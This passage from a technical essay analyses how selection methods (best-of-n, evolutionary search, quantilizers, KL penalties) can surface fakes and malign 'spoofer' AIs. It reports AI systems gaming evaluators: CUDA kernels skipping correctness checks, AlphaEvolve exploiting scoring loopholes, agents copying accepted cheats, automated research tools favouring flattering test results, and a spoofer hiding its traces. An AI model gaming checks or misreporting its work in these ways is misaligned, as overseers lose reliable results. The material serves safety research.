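Hubinger and colleagues prefer to divide the problem into parts and make a separate prediction for each, without passing results between them. Suppose the user needs three results, each with a natural probability of 0.1, and *m* is again 0.001. If a single predicted world contains all three, there is a 50% chance that it comes from a spoofer. If the results come from three separate worlds, each has a 1% chance of coming from a spoofer, and there is about a 3% chance that at least one does.

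This works only for research that people can divide in advance. Hubinger and colleagues think it rules out most versions of factored cognition, a family of methods that break a question into small pieces and feed the answers into later steps. They suggest a predictor could help find ways to divide the work.

Risk also accumulates over many separate runs. If each run has an independent probability *p* of containing a spoofer, about one in every 1/*p* runs will contain one on average. With *p* at 1%, the chance of at least one such run is 63% after 100 runs, and a user would have to stop after five runs to keep it below 5%.

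The risk is lower if the runs tend to be good or bad together. Suppose the predictor assigns a probability of either 0 or 1 to malign AIs existing in the worlds it predicts, but its users don't know which. They think there is a 1% chance that every run will contain a spoofer and a 99% chance that none will. The overall risk is then 1% whether they make 100 runs or 1,000. If the predictor instead assigns a probability between 0 and 1, its samples will vary, and the risk grows with each run.

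james.lucassen and evhub point out in *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models* that a spoofer could exploit this. By hiding all signs of itself from the internet, it could keep the predictor unsure whether it exists. The average risk per run would stay the same, but the runs would be less correlated, so a user who made many of them would be more likely to meet a spoofer at least once.

Correlation has the opposite effect on voting. Hubinger and colleagues mention comparing several similar runs and taking the majority answer. If each of three runs has an independent 1% chance of being bad, two or more are bad only 0.03% of the time. If the runs are all good or all bad together, voting doesn't help. It also fails if a single malign output can do serious damage before anyone compares the outputs, for example by attacking the computer that runs the predictor.

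### A plan with two steps

Users can also carry out part of a plan themselves and leave the rest to the predictor. james.lucassen and evhub consider a plan whose easy step works 90% of the time and whose hard step works 10% of the time. Both steps have to succeed. If *a* and *b* are the two chances, asking for one predicted world in which both steps succeeded gives a genuine success with probability:

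(1 − *m*)*ab* / [(1 − *m*)*ab* + *m*]

If each step has its own world, the user needs a genuine result from both. The probability of this is the product of (1 − *m*)*a* / [(1 − *m*)*a* + *m*] and the same expression with *b* in place of *a*. The table gives the results for three values of *m*.

| What the user does | *m* = 0.1% | *m* = 10% | *m* = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts both steps in one world | 98.9% | 45% | 8.3% |
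| Predicts each step in its own world | 98.9% | 42% | 4.3% |
| Carries out the easy step, predicts the hard one | 89% | 43% | 8.2% |
| Predicts the easy step, carries out the hard one | 10% | 8.9% | 4.7% |
| Carries out both steps | 9% | 9% | 9% |

Predicting both steps together always beats predicting one and carrying out the other. If a step fails in a predicted world, that world doesn't meet the condition and is discarded, but a failure in reality can't be discarded. Carrying out both steps is best only when there is about an even chance of a spoofer.

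Dividing a plan across separate runs helps when several of its steps are unlikely. Comparing the two formulas shows that separate worlds are better whenever *a* + *b* + *m*/(1 − *m*) is less than 1. In the table's example, *a* and *b* already add up to 1, so one world is always at least slightly better, which is why the table seems to contradict the preference for separate runs. If both steps had a 10% chance and *m* were 0.1%, separate worlds would succeed 98% of the time and a single world 91%.

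These figures assume that the steps are independent of each other, as are the runs, and that a spoofer's output is no worse than a failed plan. They also don't account for time. In another example from the essay, researchers need an average of 35 years to solve alignment but have only 25 before powerful AI arrives, with a standard deviation of five years on each estimate. Their chance of finishing in time is about 8%, and saving ten years would raise it to 50%. Researchers in that position might accept a large risk of a spoofer. james.lucassen and evhub suggest putting as much work as possible into each run, up to the point where a malign AI is likely to arise during the predicted period. They list joining runs into a longer chain as an unsolved problem.

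### Search over many generations

In evolutionary search, a language model writes variations on the best programs so far, an evaluator scores them, and the best become the starting point for the next generation. The formula for repeated best-of-*n* doesn't apply exactly, because the new variations may include programs that the original model would almost never have written in one attempt. Suppose a trick requires three changes, each with a 1 in 100 chance. All three will appear together in about one in a million attempts. But if each change raises the score, a search that keeps each one as it finds it needs only about 300 attempts. The search also finds genuine improvements faster this way, which is why people use it.

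The Japanese company Sakana AI announced a system of this kind, the AI CUDA Engineer, in February 2025. It rewrote small programs for graphics chips to run faster, and the company reported speedups of 10 to 100 times. An outside user then found that some of the programs avoided the check for correct results by exploiting a flaw in the evaluation code, according to the newsletter Import AI (2025). Sakana AI acknowledged the problem in a statement quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025).

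In *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, the company's researchers Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025) later measured the effect of such flaws. They ran a revised search on 200 tasks from a standard benchmark. The average speedup was 3.13 times, but it fell to 1.49 times when they excluded the tasks with exploitable flaws. Some programs achieved false speedups of 50 to 120 times, for instance by skipping work that the test didn't require.

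The search filtered programs for correctness and ranked them by speed. A program that passed the filter by doing less work could outrank genuine ones and be used as an example for the next generation. The drop from 3.13 to 1.49 is good evidence that fakes inflated the result. But it compares two sets of tasks, not early and late generations, so it doesn't measure how much the repeated rounds contributed. Lange and colleagues responded with a benchmark that tests each program on several kinds of input.

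In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) report similar behavior in mathematics. They applied AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's evolutionary system, to 67 problems, most of which asked for an object, such as a shape or a set of numbers, with the best possible measurements. AlphaEvolve matched the best known results in most cases and improved on them in several. It also sometimes found loopholes in the scoring, which the researchers call a "cheating phenomenon".

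Some loopholes arose because the evaluator checked only at certain points a rule that should hold everywhere. For example, if a curve must never go below zero, a program can produce one that dips below zero only between those points. Other loopholes came from evaluators that relied on cheap, unreliable language models. Georgiev and colleagues don't report how often this happened, so their account gives no value for *f*.

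AlphaEvolve also selects among objects within each generation, so the number of generations understates the total amount of selection. In its usual mode, the language model writes a program that searches for a good object, and the evaluator gives that program a fixed time to run, such as 100 seconds. The program may try millions of objects and report only the best, and the next program starts from the best object so far. A single generation can therefore turn up a flaw in the evaluator that only one object in a million would trigger.

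### Choosing which results to report

Automated research systems can produce misleading results by selection alone, without falsifying any numbers. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested two such systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, which both plan and run experiments and write a paper. The systems had to work out hidden rules about sequences of colored shapes, a task the researchers invented so that the systems couldn't have seen it in training.

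In both systems, the part that chose which experiments to report could see their results on the test set, the data held back for a final, unbiased measurement. It systematically favored experiments that did well on the test set, even when they did poorly on the training or validation data. This resembles p-hacking, in which a scientist runs many analyses and publishes the one that worked. If 20 useless methods each have a 5% chance of looking good by luck, there is a 64% chance that at least one will.

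Luo and colleagues found no sign that the systems had looked at the test data during training or deliberately picked flattering measures. But they found that both systems sometimes used a smaller or self-made dataset without mentioning it in the paper. A language model that looked for such flaws was right 51% of the time when it had only the paper, about the same as guessing, and 74% when it also had the logs and code.

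This kind of luck accumulates across rounds only if they use the same test data. Using new test data in each round would expose a method that won by luck, but a method that exploits a flaw in the evaluator keeps its advantage for as long as the flaw remains.

### Copying accepted cheats

The formulas for repeated rounds assume that fakes spread because an evaluator keeps choosing them. In Vaid's experiments with teams of agents, cheating instead spread through a shared record of teammates' work, while the models' weights stayed fixed. After seeing an accepted cheat in the record, 94% of agents cheated, compared with 4% when the record contained only honest work.

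Agents were much more likely to copy a cheat when the evaluator's verdict was shown as "accepted" than when the same cheat was shown as "rejected" or with no verdict. Telling agents that an audit had reversed the acceptance lowered copying from 96% to 68%. Just telling agents working alone that the system accepted code that passed the visible tests led 30 of 68 to cheat, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who weren't told this and had an empty record.

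But cheating also spread without acceptance. Vaid planted one cheater in networks of 256 agents and labeled nothing. The share of agents cheating rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Among agents with a cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. No evaluator was choosing winners in these networks, so cheating spread by imitation, not selection. Warnings from honest agents kept the overall share at 12%.

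The habit depended mostly on what an agent could see. When the same agent moved to a new problem with an empty record, 70% of those that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that hadn't. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. Models also differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

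Many evolutionary searches put previously selected programs in the prompt, as Lange and colleagues did with up to five at a time. A fake that passes could then spread both because it scores well and because the model imitates it. Vaid's experiments can't show how these two effects compare, because every correct program failed the faulty test, so honest work could never be selected. To separate the two effects, researchers would need tasks that agents can also complete honestly.

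## Quantilization as a limit on selection

Drawing more samples or adding more rounds makes selection stronger, and neither method sets a stopping point. A quantilizer is a rule that limits selection by picking at random from the best-scoring fraction *q* of the base distribution, instead of picking the single best sample.

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies AI safety, introduced quantilization in a paper for a 2016 workshop. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced the work, gives the example of an AI whose task is to make money on the stock market. If the AI picks the plan that should earn the most, it might crash the market, because its goal doesn't rule out crashes. A quantilizer could start from the plans that human traders are likely to try, few of which would crash the market, and pick at random from the best tenth. A crash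 would then be at most ten times as likely as if it picked at random from all of those plans.

### How the rule works

With *q* = 1 there is no selection. As *q* approaches zero, the rule approaches full optimization, which always picks the best-scoring sample the base distribution can produce. A user with a language model can approximate a quantilizer in three steps:

1. Draw *N* samples from the model.
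2. Rank them by score.
3. Pick one at random from the top *k*, where *k* = *qN*.

With *q* = 0.01, the user could draw 1,000 samples and pick one of the top ten. A user who already knows which score marks the top 1% can instead draw until a sample reaches that score, which takes 100 draws on average.

*Quantilization*, a reference page on the internet forum LessWrong, describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. The three steps are easy to carry out, but they work only if the draws include good samples. Finding a plan that a model would write once in a trillion attempts takes a directed search, whose results no longer follow the base distribution. In a discussion in Forethought's newsletter, a researcher behind a related proposal said that how to train a quantilizer is an open problem.

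### The bound on costs

Let *b*(*a*) be the probability of a sample *a* under the base distribution and *P*(*a*) its probability under the quantilizer. If *a* is in the top fraction, *P*(*a*) equals *b*(*a*)/*q*. If it is below the cutoff, *P*(*a*) is zero, and samples exactly at the cutoff share whatever probability is left. So for every sample:

*P*(*a*) ≤ *b*(*a*)/*q*

Now suppose each sample has a cost of zero or more. Multiplying both sides by the cost and adding up over all samples gives:

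expected cost with the quantilizer ≤ (expected cost without selection)/*q*

A 0.1-quantilizer's expected cost is therefore at most 10 times that of an unselected sample, and a 0.01-quantilizer's is at most 100 times. The user doesn't need to know which samples are costly, only that unselected samples have a low cost on average. The proof doesn't work for negative costs, because multiplying by a negative number reverses the inequality.

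The same bound holds exactly for the three-step version. *N* draws contain *N* × *b*(*a*) copies of *a* on average, and the user picks each copy with probability at most 1/*k*. The probability of ending up with *a* is therefore at most *N* × *b*(*a*)/*k*, which equals *b*(*a*)/*q*.

### Why the rule suits unknown costs

Suppose a user wants the highest possible average score, but the expected harm must never exceed 1/*q* times that of an unselected sample, no matter which samples are harmful. If only one sample is harmful, the expected harm rises by the same factor as that sample's probability. Any sample could be the harmful one, so no sample's probability can rise more than 1/*q*-fold. The user gets the highest average score within this limit by raising the best-scoring sample's probability as far as allowed, then the next best, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1. This selects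 from exactly the top fraction *q* of samples, so the rule is a quantilizer.

A method that always picks one sample has no such protection. If that sample had a probability of one in a billion, always picking it can multiply the expected harm by a billion. The same is true of methods that pick the action with the best combination of a high score and human-like behavior, as Carey (2019) points out in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*

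Accepting anything above a fixed score isn't enough either, because an AI could reach the score by building a full optimizer and handing the task to it. MIRI notes that a quantilizer would rarely do this if such plans are rare in the base distribution.

Quantilizing is the best rule only for users who know nothing about which samples are harmful. Someone who knew that all the fakes were in the top 0.1% of scores could skip those and pick from the next 1%, avoiding every fake without selecting more strongly. Du and colleagues' robot planner did something similar by discarding videos with suspiciously high scores.

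### The chance of picking a fake

If a fake has a cost of 1 and every other sample has a cost of 0, the expected cost is the probability of a fake. A quantilizer therefore returns a fake with probability at most *f*/*q*. When one unselected sample in 1,000 is fake, this limit is 1% at *q* = 0.1 and 10% at *q* = 0.01. At *q* = 0.001 the limit is 100%, so it gives no protection.

Best-of-*n* has a similar limit, *nf*, because it makes any sample at most *n* times as likely. The table compares the two for *f* = 0.001 and *g* = 0.01, assuming fakes score highest and genuine successes come next.

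| Method | Fake | Genuine success | Visible failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1-quantilizer | 1.0% | 10% | 89% |
| Best of 10 | 1.0% | 9.5% | 90% |
| 0.01-quantilizer | 10% | 90% | 0% |
| Best of 100 | 9.5% | 57% | 33% |
| 0.001-quantilizer | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Best of 1,000 | 63% | 37% | 0% |

The 0.01-quantilizer is no safer than best-of-100. Most of the protection comes from limiting the number of samples, and picking at random from the top ones adds little. The quantilizer does return more genuine successes, because 100 draws often include no passing sample. The three-step version with 1,000 draws returns a genuine success just over 80% of the time and a fake 10% of the time, but it takes ten times as many samples as best-of-100.

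The 1% in the first row also understates the risk of ending up with a fake, because most of the 0.1-quantilizer's outputs are failures. It returns one fake for every ten genuine successes, the same ratio as a pass-or-fail filter, so a user who discards the failures and tries again ends up with a fake 9.1% of the time. When fakes score highest, a quantilizer can avoid favoring them over genuine successes, but it can't produce a lower ratio of fakes to genuine successes than the filter does.

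### Agents with corrupted rewards

Picking at random matters more when a system has already found every option, because stopping the search early can no longer limit selection. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna et al., 2017) studies an agent in this position. The agent moves between states and observes a reward between 0 and 1 in each. In a corrupt state, the observed reward differs from the true one. For example, a household robot might discover that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then shows the maximum reward.

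They first proved that no agent can avoid the problem without some assumption about the corruption. If the robot leaves the shower and bakes cakes, the reward for baking might be the corrupt one, and the robot can't tell from anything it observes. They therefore assumed that only a small share *ε* of states is corrupt. They also assumed that the agent can reach any state and stay there, and that high true rewards are common, with at least half of the states worth 0.5 or more, at least a tenth worth 0.9 or more, and so on.

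Their quantilizing agent wanders until it has visited every state. It then picks at random among the states with an observed reward of at least *δ*, and stays in the one it picked. At least a share 1 − *δ* of all states qualifies, so the chance of picking a corrupt one is at most *ε*/(1 − *δ*). Any other qualifying state is truly worth at least *δ*. The average true reward is therefore at least:

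*δ* × [1 − *ε*/(1 − *δ*)]

This is highest when *δ* = 1 − √*ε*, which gives an average reward of at least (1 − √*ε*)². If 0.1% of states are corrupt, the agent should pick among states with an observed reward of about 0.97 or more. It then has at most a 3.2% chance of picking a corrupt state, and its average reward is at most about 0.06 below the best possible. Under the same assumptions, an agent that maximizes observed reward can miss nearly all of the possible reward, and so can one that tries to infer the true rewards from the observed ones.

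Randomizing helps because corrupt states tend to be the ones an optimizer selects. Everitt and colleagues note that it would achieve nothing if corrupt states were scattered at random.

They tested this on a grid of 25 tiles. The grid had one, two or four goal tiles with a true reward of 0.9, one corrupt tile that showed a reward of 1 but had a true reward of 0, and empty tiles with a true reward of 0.1. They compared quantilizing agents with Q-learning, a standard method that learns which actions lead to the most reward, and with a softmax version of Q-learning that chooses actions more randomly. The table gives the average true reward after a million steps, over 100 runs.

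| Agent | One goal tile | Two goal tiles | Four goal tiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Softmax Q-learning | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Quantilizing, *δ* = 0.2 | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Quantilizing, *δ* = 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Quantilizing, *δ* = 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.77 |

The Q-learning agent observed an average reward of about 0.92 in all three settings because it spent nearly all its time on the corrupt tile. An agent that picked evenly among the corrupt tile and the goal tiles would average 0.45 with one goal tile, 0.60 with two and 0.72 with four. The results with two and four goal tiles are close to these averages. With one goal tile and the stricter thresholds, the results are far lower, so those agents must have chosen the corrupt tile much more than half the time.

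The results also varied greatly between runs. A quantilizing agent that settles on a goal tile earns about 0.9 per step, while one that settles on the corrupt tile earns almost nothing. The guarantee covers only the average, so a single run can still go badly.

### What the random choice is over

In an example from Everitt and colleagues, one action leads to a good state and many others lead to the same corrupt state. An agent that picks an action at random nearly always ends up in the corrupt state, while an agent that picks one of the two states at random ends up there only half the time.

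Whole strategies have the same problem. If many routes lead to one corrupt state, most of the high-scoring strategies may get their reward from it, and picking among them at random doesn't help. To avoid this, Everitt and colleagues group strategies by the states that supply their rewards, but they consider this version too demanding to use in practice.

For a language model, this means that the total probability of all fakes matters. If the model can write the same cheat in a thousand ways, a quantilizer may return that cheat often even though each version is rare.

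Quantilizing works best when honest solutions are plentiful and score nearly as well as fakes. In one boat racing game, an agent learned to circle a lagoon and hit the same targets repeatedly, and it lost every race. Circling scored only about 20% more than a winning strategy. Everitt and colleagues suggest that a quantilizer could choose from a large range of winning strategies by giving up only about that much of the score.

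### Tests with human demonstrations

Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks. For each task, people recorded attempts. Carey ranked these by a deliberately flawed score and trained a model to imitate only the best-scoring fraction *q*. One comparison model imitated all the attempts, and another used reinforcement learning to maximize the flawed score.

In the first task, a car between two hills had to reach a finish line quickly, but the score rewarded being far to the right. The optimizer stayed on the right-hand hill and never went to the finish line. In the second, a one-legged robot had to stay upright and move forward, but the score measured how far it leaned forward, so the optimizer leaned forward and fell over. The third was a pinball game in which players can collect points indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers. Carey counted this as cheating and deducted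 points for it from the true score.

The quantilizers achieved better true results than the optimizer on all three tasks. But plain imitation also avoided the cheats, and the quantilizers clearly beat it only on the robot task with *q* = 0.01. On the other two tasks, they did somewhat worse than imitation. Pinball was the only task with a theoretical guarantee, because the true score there could never be higher than the flawed one.

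The number of recordings may explain some of this. The top 1% is about 38 of the 3,835 robot attempts, but only about four of the 380 pinball games. Carey also notes that the guarantee applies to an exact quantilizer, whereas these models learned an approximation from limited data. The experiments support quantilizing over full optimization but are only weak evidence that it is better than ordinary imitation.

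### When the base distribution contains fakes

The guaranteed limit is a multiple of *f*, so it is low only if the base distribution rarely produces fakes. If *f* were 0.8%, the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's comparison, a 0.1-quantilizer could return a fake up to 8% of the time.

If a spoofer has prior probability *m*, picking at random from the top fraction *q* of samples selects it with probability at most *m*/*q*. Picking from the top 1% is therefore about as risky as picking the best of 100 samples.

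Prompts can also use up part of the limit. *RyanCarey's Shortform* (RyanCarey, 2021) suggests viewing a prompted language model as a quantilizer over human writing, where *q* is the probability that a person would write the prompt. A long, specific prompt might have a probability of one in a billion, which could make dangerous text up to a billion times as likely. If a user then picks from the best tenth of the answers, that could add another factor of ten.

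This is a worst case, in which the prompt appears only in dangerous documents. Many rare prompts are harmless, like the forecast that names particular rainy days. The quantilizer's risk of picking a fake depends on how common fakes are among unselected answers to the prompt in use. Users can measure this rate directly for fakes an expert could recognize, but not for perfect ones.

### Do quantilizers help with generative models?

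In *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, Jermyn (2022) doubts that quantilizing adds much safety to a model that predicts text. The natural base distribution would come from a prompt that describes a good person explaining how they would do the task. A single sample is then about as capable as such a person, and about as safe unless the model imitates someone who only believes they are good.

To get better work, the user has to lower *q* or ask for a more capable author. With many samples, the model may imitate a biologist having the best insight of their life, or a deceptive AI posing as a biologist. Jermyn concludes that a quantilizer is more dangerous than the underlying model to the extent that it is more powerful. Quantilization also uses a lot of computing power. Picking from the top 0.1% takes about 1,000 samples and provides only about 10 bits of selection, so Jermyn suspects that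 a larger model would be a better use of that computing power.

One commenter replied that quantilizers are meant to be safer than optimizers when the training data is safe and the task doesn't require much selection, not to make generative models safer. The commenter thought unsafe training data was a bigger danger than selection, and suggested training a second model on the selected outputs to avoid generating many samples each time.

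This reply seems right about the comparison with optimizers, but it doesn't refute Jermyn's main point. The bound limits how much worse than the model a quantilizer can be, and it rises in proportion to the strength of selection. Another commenter pointed out that the guarantee also requires the hidden harm to be limited. If one sample in a billion could do almost unlimited harm, no practical number of checks would reveal the average harm of unselected samples. Jermyn agreed and was skeptical that anyone could find a useful limit.

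A third commenter proposed asking only for the work of a fairly good biologist, training the model on its own outputs, and letting what counts as fairly good work improve over time. Jermyn thought this might be safer than asking for superhuman work directly, but wasn't reassured, because a gradual path could still lead from an ordinary person to a dangerous AI. The limit also multiplies with each round of training, as it does for repeated best-of-*n*.

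### Many decisions in a row

MIRI reports that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games, and a small example shows why. Suppose a trick takes three moves and the base distribution gives each required move a 1 in 10 chance, so the trick has a 1 in 1,000 chance overall. If the required move scores highest every time, a 0.1-quantilizer that chooses each move separately is certain to perform the trick. If it instead chooses among complete three-move plans, the trick's probability can rise to at most 1 in 100.

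Choosing among complete plans preserves the bound, but leaves little room to improve each decision when a plan contains many. If 100 decisions share a total factor of ten equally, each gets a factor of about 1.02, which means picking from the best 98% of options.

When each bad decision does separate harm, the factors don't multiply, so the total expected harm is still at most 1/*q* times what unselected decisions would have caused. But the chance of at least one fake grows with the number of decisions, as it does over separate runs of a predictor.

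### Other assumptions about errors

The guarantee assumes that the score leaves out only costs. Carey worked out what happens under other assumptions by treating a sample's true value as its score plus a hidden part that the score misses. In all cases, the hidden part must average at least −*k* across the human demonstrations, so a small *k* means that people rarely do harm that the score leaves out.

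| What the hidden part can contain | Approach with the best guarantee |
|---|---|
| Unlimited harm but limited benefit | Quantilizing |
| Unlimited benefit but limited harm | Full optimization or imitation |
| Unlimited harm and unlimited benefit | Imitation |

Fakes mostly fit the first row. A fake does harm that its score doesn't show, while an honest result that the evaluator underrates is usually worth only a limited amount more than its score.

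The third row describes actions with large, unpredictable consequences. Suppose half of the ordinary options eventually gain 1,000 and the other half lose 1,000, for reasons unrelated to the score. An ordinary option picked at random is worth 0 on average. But if the top-scoring tenth happens to contain only losing options, a 0.1-quantilizer's average falls to −1,000. MIRI lists both this and repeated games as known weaknesses.

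### Choosing *q*

If the hidden part can never be positive, a quantilizer's guaranteed value is the average score of the top fraction *q*, minus *k*/*q*. Suppose scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The top fraction then averages 1 − *q*/2, so the guarantee is:

1 − *q*/2 − *k*/*q*

The guarantee is highest when *q* = √(2*k*). With *k* at 0.005, the best choice is *q* = 0.1, which guarantees 0.90, compared with about 0.50 for an unselected sample. If the base distribution had 100 times less hidden harm, the best *q* would be 0.01, which is only ten times as much selection. If *k* is 0.5 or more, it is best not to select at all.

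Users rarely know *k*, so in practice they have to check how results change as selection gets stronger. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) calls the best strength the "hacking threshold", because selection stronger than this distorts the output without raising the true reward. True reward can also fall at first and rise later, so users need to measure it at several strengths.

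### Asking for less

The same choice arises when a user decides how impressive a result to request in a prompt. Hubinger and colleagues describe a cautious option they call asking for less, in which users request only work that people would be likely to produce. They expect developers to need other techniques beyond that level. Carefully chosen conditions can raise the limit somewhat, but not past what a conceivable human society could produce.

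A user can look for this limit by making requests harder in small steps and checking the quality of the results with a measure other than the original score. When harder requests stop bringing better results, it makes sense to stop. The predictor may have reached the limit of its ability, in which case stopping loses nothing, or the harder requests may be excluding modest honest results while fakes still get through. The method depends on the checks catching fakes, because a fake that passes them looks like an improvement.

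A decision transformer learns from records of behavior and the total reward each attempt earned. A user can then enter a reward, and the model produces behavior likely to earn it. A commenter on Jermyn's essay pointed out that such data make quantilizing trivial. If the user asks for a reward in the top 5% of those on record, an accurate model behaves like a 0.05-quantilizer.

Asking for a moderate reward can also avoid the extreme scores where fakes may be concentrated. In the earlier example with bell-curve scores, about 22% of answers that score close to 70 are wrong, compared with about 70% of those that score close to 100. If the user asks for a higher reward than any on record, the model has no matching examples to imitate, so the bound no longer applies.

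The recorded rewards are still only observations, so asking for a moderate reward doesn't exclude fakes with moderate scores. For example, a cook who invents refrigerator readings writes 4 °C because it looks ordinary.

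## Penalties, softer sampling and pessimism as limits on selection

A quantilizer limits how much more likely each sample can become. Developers who train language models with reinforcement learning usually limit the average change instead. They subtract a penalty from the average score, equal to *β* times the KL divergence.

### The penalty as a Bayesian update

The best distribution under this penalty gives each sample *a* a probability of:

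*b*(*a*) × exp(*r*(*a*)/*β*) / *Z*

Here *b*(*a*) is the sample's base probability, *r*(*a*) is its score, and *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a one-step proof. The quantity to maximize equals a constant minus *β* times the KL divergence from this distribution, so it is largest when the divergence is zero, which happens when the two distributions are the same.

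In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022), Korbak, Perez and Buckley interpret the formula as Bayes' theorem. The base distribution is the prior, the score is the evidence, and *β* sets how much each point of score counts. Without the penalty, training would put all the probability on the top-scoring samples, even if the score were perfect. Filtering is the extreme case, in which the evidence completely rules out any sample that fails the filter.

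A high score counts in a fake's favor just as it does for a genuine success. Suppose one sample in 100 is a genuine success that scores 0.9, one in 1,000 is a fake that scores 1, and the rest are failures that score 0.

| *β* | Genuine success | Fake | Visible failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5.7% | 0.7% | 94% |
| 0.2 | 44% | 7.3% | 49% |
| 0.1 | 78% | 21% | 1% |
| 0.05 | 58% | 42% | 0% |

As the penalty weakens, genuine successes first replace failures, and then fakes replace genuine successes. If fakes and genuine successes had the same score, there would be one fake for every ten genuine successes at any *β*, as with a filter. To choose *β* well, a developer therefore has to know how common fakes are and how far they outscore genuine successes.

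Hubinger and colleagues note that an explicit penalty often changes little in practice compared with stopping training at the same KL divergence. It can produce a higher score for the same divergence, but not higher true quality.

### A small average can hide a large change

A cap on KL divergence has the weakness already seen with best-of-*n*: a rare fake can become common at little cost. If training raises a fake's probability from *f* to *α* and leaves the other samples in their original proportions, the divergence is:

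*α* log(*α*/*f*) + (1 − *α*) log[(1 − *α*)/(1 − *f*)]

Only the logarithm of the fake's increase counts, and only in proportion to *α*.

A 0.1-quantilizer has a KL divergence of 2.3 nats from the original predictor, because every sample it can return is ten times as likely as it was under that predictor. It can raise a one-in-a-million fake to at most one in 100,000. A 2.3-nat cap on KL divergence alone limits only the average increase in log probability, so the same fake could appear 20% of the time. If the fake had started at one in a billion, the quantilizer's limit would be 1,000 times lower, but the KL cap would still allow 13%. Training that maximizes the score under such a cap will raise the fake to the maximum rate allowed if it outscores everything else and the other samples tie.

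### When scores have heavy tails

If scores are heavy-tailed under the base distribution, limiting KL divergence from it may not limit the average score at all. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that in this case, for any average score, however high, and any KL limit above zero, some distribution within the limit reaches that score.

The proof works by making extreme scores slightly more common. Suppose the chance of a score above *t* is originally 1/*t*³, and a model is changed to produce such scores often enough to add about 10 to its average. If *t* is 1,000, they must make up 1% of its samples, which gives a KL divergence of 0.15 nats from the original distribution. If *t* is a million, one in 100,000 samples is enough, and the divergence is only 0.0003 nats. If the original chance of a score above *t* were *e*⁻ᵗ instead, the divergence would be about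 10 nats in both cases.

A model like this scores far higher on average than the base model but behaves almost exactly like it, so its work is hardly any better. But Kwa and colleagues also proved that weakening the penalty raises the average true value without limit if errors and true values are independent, both have light tails, and true value has no upper limit.

The first theorem shows that bad distributions exist, but it doesn't show that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think training with a fixed *β* is more likely to let both the score and the divergence grow. They are more worried about developers who hold the divergence at a target, because a model can then raise its score by making rare fakes more extreme while the quality of its other answers falls. Capping scores prevents the problem but can cause others. For example, a trading program with capped rewards would have no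 reason to prefer a moderate loss to a huge one.

They then measured the tails of the score distributions of two open reward models, Starling 7B and one with 1.4 billion parameters. On 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model, Starling's scores roughly followed a bell curve. Its scores on random strings were harder to classify. They also searched directly for strings that Starling would score highly. A model that output the best of these strings 1% of the time would diverge from the Llama model by 13 nats and raise its average score by only about 0.02.

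So these reward models probably have light tails, although the search covered a tiny part of the possible texts. Selecting with them can still make results worse, as a Starling 7B reward model did when it lowered accuracy on Gui and colleagues' coding task. Kwa and colleagues suggest that overoptimization in such models comes from errors that depend on quality, which their reassuring theorem excludes.

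### Staying close to a predictor of a trusted person

Even a strict KL penalty only keeps a model close to its base distribution, which is a prediction of what people would do. Suppose a trusted person never takes a certain action, but the predictor gives it a probability of one in 1,000. The predictor is still very accurate. An agent that takes that action once in 1,000 times matches the predictor perfectly, but its KL divergence from the person is infinite.

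In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) proved that this gap is widest in unfamiliar situations. They studied an ideal predictor that considers every program that could describe the person and gives shorter programs more weight. For each program, there is a slightly longer one that behaves identically until something new happens, such as the first power cut, and then does whatever earns the most reward. Records from before the power cut fit both programs equally well, so they can't rule out the longer one.

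If the extra instructions take 20 bits, the predictor gives the longer program about a millionth of the shorter one's weight. After the power cut, an agent can therefore switch to pure reward-seeking for a total penalty of about 20 bits, or 14 nats, however long it continues. More data helps only by making simple new events rarer, and Cohen and colleagues proved that this happens extremely slowly. A quantilizer choosing among complete plans would restrict the agent more here, because a penalty limit of 14 nats lets the agent follow a one-in-a-million plan every time.

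They tested part of the argument with Mixtral, an open language model. An agent trained from Mixtral played a teacher, while Mixtral itself wrote the student's replies. The agent's reward depended on how positive a second model judged those replies to be, and its total KL divergence over a conversation was limited to 10 or 20 nats. The agent learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. Once both sides had fallen silent, staying silent added almost no KL divergence.

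A divergence budget of 10 nats is enough to raise an outcome's probability from one in 22,000 to certainty. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps answering remarks like "I didn't want to bother you" with silence. When GPT-3.5 compared transcripts, it rated the untrained model's above the 10-nat agent's 85% of the time. In longer conversations with the same total budget, the agent was silent at least as often, so a low divergence per word gives little assurance against this behavior.

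The experiment shows an agent exploiting a simple behavior that its base model hadn't ruled out. It doesn't test the claim that the highest-reward behavior is usually simple. Real language models also only approximate the ideal predictor.

Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious base model. It gives each action the lowest probability that any sufficiently plausible description of the trusted person would give it, and assigns the remaining probability to a request for help. With high probability, it never makes an action more likely than the person would, so a KL limit relative to it is at least as strict as one relative to the person. Nobody yet knows how to build a practical version. It also wouldn't prevent fakes that the person might produce, such as temperatures made up by a tired cook.

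### Soft best-of-*n*

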